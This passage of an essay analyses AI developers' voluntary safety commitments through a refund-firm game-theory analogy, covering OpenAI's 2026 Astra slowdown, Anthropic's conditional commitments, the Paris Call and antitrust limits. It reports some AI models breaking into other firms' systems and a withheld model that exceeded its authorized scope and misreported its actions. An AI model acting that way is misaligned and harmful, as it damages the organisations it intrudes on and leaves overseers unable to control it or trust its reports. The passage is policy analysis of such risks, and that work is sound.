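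Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. The conditions are stricter than that criticism might suggest, and the duty to announce a change is valuable because many promises are dropped without notice. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and being stricter than a careless rival may be a low standard. If one refund firm raised its review threshold from $200 to $1,000, the other could raise its own to $900 and still be stricter. If the first firm dropped review altogether, the second could keep its promise by reviewing a handful of claims.

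The clause may also help, because unlike an irrevocable commitment, it preserves the threat of matching a rival's cut in review. That threat helps to sustain review in the repeated refund game. But it can deter only a rival that would mind being matched, and a small developer trying to catch up with OpenAI may have little to lose.

### OpenAI slows down

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

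Eleven days later, OpenAI revealed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

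Fortune (2026) called the delay of OpenAI's Astra model the first time that the company had paused any AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that it might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The delay is the best evidence against the view that developers never keep their pledges under competitive pressure.

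The pledge deserves more credit for some parts of the slowdown than for others. The restrictions on Astra fit it closely. The framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI announced the restrictions the day after it reached its conclusion about Astra. It also acted on a suspicion, when a company trying to avoid its commitment could have waited for firmer evidence.

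Other measures followed an accident in which some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its research models from executing code or using tools with internet access. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, so these measures didn't depend on its crossing a threshold. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the break-in, although in its own statement it listed the incident as one of two developments behind the slowdown.

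Self-interest could also explain a good deal. A model that can break into other companies' systems can also damage its developer's own systems. OpenAI was under political pressure too. US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that more than 1,000 tech employees signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI.

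The pledge probably shaped what OpenAI did about Astra, because staff had agreed in advance on a threshold and a response. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have kept the pledge if its main rivals had not been under scrutiny at the same time. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, so slowing down put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than usual.

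In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its actions.

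This decision is weaker evidence for public pledges than the August slowdown. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It has no separate categories for exceeding authority or misreporting actions, so OpenAI seems to have applied a largely internal standard. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since businesses don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did. The wait for a replacement was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A retailer in a similar position would be delaying an upgrade to its refund agent while the old one kept working.

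Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI partly agrees. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, repeats the company's promise to slow or stop when safety requires it, and calls for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when developers should do so. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and a company that has just taken on the burden of slowing down has an obvious interest in its rivals sharing it. That interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one, and the refund firms would also want a joint commitment.

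### A bond that binds only if the rival signs

A refund firm could make its commitment depend on its rival from the beginning. Suppose each firm can sign a bond under which it forfeits more than $30,000 for every month without review, but the bond takes effect only if the other firm signs too. If both sign, both keep their review and each makes $100,000 a month. If either refuses, neither is bound, both drop review, and each makes $70,000 a month.

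| Firm A's choice | Firm B signs | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional bonds: A signs** | 10 | 7 |
| **Conditional bonds: A refuses** | 7 | 7 |
| **Unconditional bonds: A signs** | 10 | 5 |
| **Unconditional bonds: A refuses** | 13 | 7 |

If A signs a conditional bond, it makes 10 or 7 and never 5, so signing can't leave it worse off. An unconditional bond only moves the prisoner's dilemma to the decision to sign, because A does better by refusing to sign, whatever B does.

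The rival is also well placed to enforce the bond. If A stopped reviewing while B was still bound, B's monthly profit would fall from $100,000 to $50,000. B would want at least $50,000 a month to excuse this, but A would gain only $30,000, so they couldn't agree on a price. Releasing both firms would leave each with $70,000, which neither wants. They would agree to cancel the bond only if it became more profitable for both to drop review than to keep it, perhaps because shoppers had stopped noticing and neither firm expected the other to cut prices.

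In practice, preparing a bond costs money. A one-year bond would be worth $360,000 to A if both firms signed. If lawyers charge A $10,000 to prepare it, signing makes sense for A if B has at least a 3% chance of signing too. But if each firm is sure that the other will refuse, neither will pay the lawyers.

Economists use the term "assurance contract" for a pledge to contribute only if enough others do. Crowdfunding websites apply this idea when they return backers' money if a project misses its target. Tabarrok (1998), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, proposed that if the scheme fails, the people who signed should be paid. Suppose an online marketplace offered $15,000 to either of two refund firms if it signed alone. Each firm would do better by signing, whatever it expected the other to do, so both would sign and the marketplace would pay nothing.

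*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and colleagues, 2010) shows that in a two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can play the original game without one. Each refund firm can secure 7 by dropping review, so commitments could support a result of 10 each. They could also support a lopsided deal in which A skips its reviews in half of all months and B never does, which gives A an average of 11.5 and B 7.5. The theorem does not determine which of these results the firms would reach, and it assumes that the commitments work perfectly once made.

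Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) applied a related idea to AI in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They modeled a race in which developers can work safely or go faster by taking risks, and more successful strategies spread. Punishing everyone who took risks could do harm, because it also discouraged risks that would have benefited society. The better scheme let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punished only signatories that broke it. This worked across all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the punishment.

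Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges, the pledges in that model carry a sanction. The model is a simplification, and its results don't show that real developers would sign. A conditional bond works only if the rival prefers safeguards at both firms to safeguards at neither. If Firm B expected to drive Firm A out of business once both had dropped review, and valued that prospect at 12, it would refuse to sign. A developer that thinks it can win the race to powerful AI may refuse for the same reason.

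### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

When Anthropic dropped its pause, it added three commitments that depend on other developers, listed in Appendix A of the scaling policy. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | Evidence that Anthropic needs about rivals | What Anthropic promises |
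|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is in the lead** | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Rivals have strong safety measures** | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay if necessary |
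| **A rival has a better safeguard** | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it for no more cost or effort | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The commitments resemble the conditional bond in one respect, since none of them makes Anthropic wait while a careless rival overtakes it. If such a rival is close behind, Anthropic hasn't promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing even then. Delaying when in the lead is a relatively small sacrifice, because a developer that is six months ahead will wait at most about six months.

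The second scenario comes closest to the refund firms' bond, but its condition is much harder to meet. The refund bond depends on whether the rival has signed, which anyone can check quickly, while Anthropic's commitment depends on whether all its relevant rivals are actually safe. A single rival that is careless, or merely secretive, releases Anthropic from the promise. Suppose four rivals are close to the frontier, all of them are safe, and each has an 80% chance of being able to prove it. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four can prove it is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%.

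Two developers with policies like this could also wait for each other indefinitely. If each promised to match the other's safety measures once it had strong evidence of them, both could keep their promises whether they were both careful or both careless. A rival can't trigger Anthropic's commitment by signing an agreement.

Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough evidence to tell whether a scenario applies, and hopes that developers will invest in showing others how safe they are. This is difficult because evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. METR, an independent evaluator, used internal data to study how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers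 move faster.

Anthropic has declared that it has met the research threshold, so its promises to delay now depend mainly on what it can learn about other developers. Of the three commitments, the one to match a better safeguard requires the least information and is the only one that never requires a delay.

A refund firm has an easier task because it doesn't have to judge how carefully its rival reviews claims. It can make its bond depend on whether the rival has signed the same contract with the same auditor. The auditor can then examine both firms' records without showing either firm the other's.

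### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

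After a summer in which several companies' models broke into other organizations' systems, a shared alert from one developer might help another avoid the same mistake. But the Paris Call requires so little restraint that a company loses almost nothing by signing without its rivals. A promise to delay dangerous models would have been riskier for signatories, since Google and Meta could have gone ahead while OpenAI and Anthropic waited.

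If such a promise took effect only once every company had signed, the signers would be protected, but any one company could block the agreement. If ten companies each independently had a 90% chance of signing, all ten would sign only 35% of the time. An agreement that needed only eight signatures would take effect 93% of the time, but its members might then face two rivals that hadn't signed. That could be acceptable if the two were small, but if they were Google and Meta, the signers would soon want to leave, as the banks did when their largest American competitors left the net-zero alliance.

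### What rivals may legally agree

An agreement between competitors about how carefully to work can also break antitrust law. The refund firms' bond would raise their combined profit from 14 to 20, which on its own looks a lot like the result of a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defense.

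In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would make bad decisions from x-rays alone. The Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because they had no good evidence that insurers' use of x-rays harmed patients. Two firms that agreed to keep human review would likewise need evidence that the review helped shoppers.

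In the refund example they would have it, at least at first. Unreviewed mistakes cost each firm's shoppers $110,000 a month, far more than the roughly $30,000 they might gain from lower prices if both firms dropped review. Once the agent was so reliable that reviewers caught nothing, the agreement would only keep prices up and refunds slow. An expiry date, or a regular test of whether review still catches mistakes, would therefore help legally as well as financially.

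Even agreements with a clear public benefit can prompt antitrust investigations. In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government planned to require. The US Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, then closed it a few months later without taking action. A smaller firm's lawyers might still advise it to avoid the risk of being investigated.

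Companies that agree on a minimum standard can also end up agreeing not to exceed it. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they were able to do so. If refund firms agreed to review every claim above $200, they should remain free to review smaller claims and to advertise that they do.

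Publicly announcing a conditional promise carries some legal risk, even without any agreement. In 2004, the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that the company would stop competing for its rival's customers but would resume the price war if the rival didn't do the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A promise to keep human review as long as a competitor does is easier to defend because it concerns the quality of a service, though it would still be wise to leave prices out of it.

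The firms run less risk if someone else sets the rule. A legislature can require both to use human review, and a standards body can set a minimum standard through an open process that includes customers. An online marketplace can make review of large claims a condition for every seller, as long as the sellers didn't arrange this among themselves. The refund firms then deal only with the marketplace and don't have to promise each other anything.
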